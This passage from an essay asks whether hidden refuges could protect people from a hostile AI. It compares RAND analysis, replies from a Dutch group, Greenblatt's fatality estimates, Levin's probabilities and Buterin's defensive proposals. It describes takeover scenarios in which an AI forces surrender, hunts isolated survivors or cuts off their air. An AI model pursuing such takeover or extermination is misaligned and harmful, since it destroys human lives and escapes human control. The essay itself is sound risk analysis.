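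Some supporters of refuges accept much of this. In 2022 a small working group planning refuges claimed they could be unusually effective, but limited the claim to dangers that no agent was directing. This would include an engineered pandemic once it was spreading, but not an AI that adapted its search to whatever the occupants did.

Baum and colleagues were more hopeful about refuges in general, though the abstract and summary of their paper do not mention AI. Their ideal is "surface-independence," complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which they thought a refuge might achieve underground, underwater or in space. This would protect very well against fallout or disease, but less clearly against AI, because depth does not stop a machine that can dig, and in *AI 2027* the robots have spread through the solar system within five years. They also recommend that a refuge be secret but easy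 to reach, and isolated but able to monitor the outside world. These qualities would conflict if an AI were hunting the occupants.

Vermeer's work at RAND gives some support to the idea that isolation could protect people from an AI. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change. They judged that some people would survive even the detonation of all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. To cause extinction, the AI would need to have that as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or trick people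 into helping, and keep operating after society collapsed.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. After the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had won control by forcing a surrender could then kill the rest by any method and over any length of time. This last point is the most damaging for refuges, because isolated communities might well survive a first attack, as Vermeer argues, but an AI that could support itself would have as long as it liked to find them.

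The Dutch queen and cabinet had left for London a day before the bombing, and they continued as a government in exile until the Netherlands was free. They could do so because Britain was still fighting and eventually had powerful allies. A government hiding from an AI that controlled the whole world would have nowhere comparable to go.

Other writers dispute how many people an AI takeover would kill. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people and have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He expects industrial expansion to be the largest cause of extinction. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, so even an AI that cared about them very slightly might spare them. It could destroy the biosphere and still keep some people alive in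 a shelter.

Unlike people in a Cold War bunker, the occupants of such a shelter would depend on the same power that had made the outside unlivable. Building one in advance would not help much, because an AI willing to save people could build a better one and an unwilling AI could cut off the air.

Levin thinks Greenblatt's middle outcomes are unlikely. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill around half of the passengers. Overall, he puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny captive remnant, at 29 percent, and the chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people at 8 percent. If AI takes over, he expects 89 percent of people to die.

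If Levin is right, refuges would help in few cases, because most outcomes would be either too mild to require them or too severe to survive in one. The airliner comparison does not quite settle this, though. A refuge matters most when a disaster kills nearly everyone, and figures about killing half do not distinguish a hundred survivors from none. Levin's 29 percent also combines extinction with captivity, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a few free people would be left.

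Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people could make the world as a whole much harder to attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, fast testing threefold, and stronger immune defenses by half as much again:

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Defenses that cut transmission by a factor of 18 would reduce that to one or fewer, and the disease could no longer spread. Buterin thinks the defenses need not be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

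The idea that refuges could deter an AI resembles the American argument for very hard missile silos, which supporters said would leave the Soviet Union unsure that an attack would succeed. But those silos held missiles that could strike back. People farming in a hidden refuge would deter an AI only if they could threaten it later, which would also give it more reason to hunt them. Air filters in every building would be a better deterrent because they would protect billions of people, including those who run power plants, command armies and could still switch computers off.

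Buterin's plan also needs defenders whom the hostile AI does not control and whose systems it cannot hack. He wants each person to have a local AI loyal to them. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo objected that humanity never learns to make such an AI in this ending of the scenario. That is a fair description of *AI 2027*, but it does not show that the real world would go the same way.

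*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might avoid destruction: AI never becomes powerful enough, people ban it, its goals are harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. None of these involves a refuge. The paper's definition of destruction also includes a human population that stays drastically reduced for thousands of years. By that standard, if a hundred people hid successfully, humanity would still not have survived unless their descendants could eventually leave.
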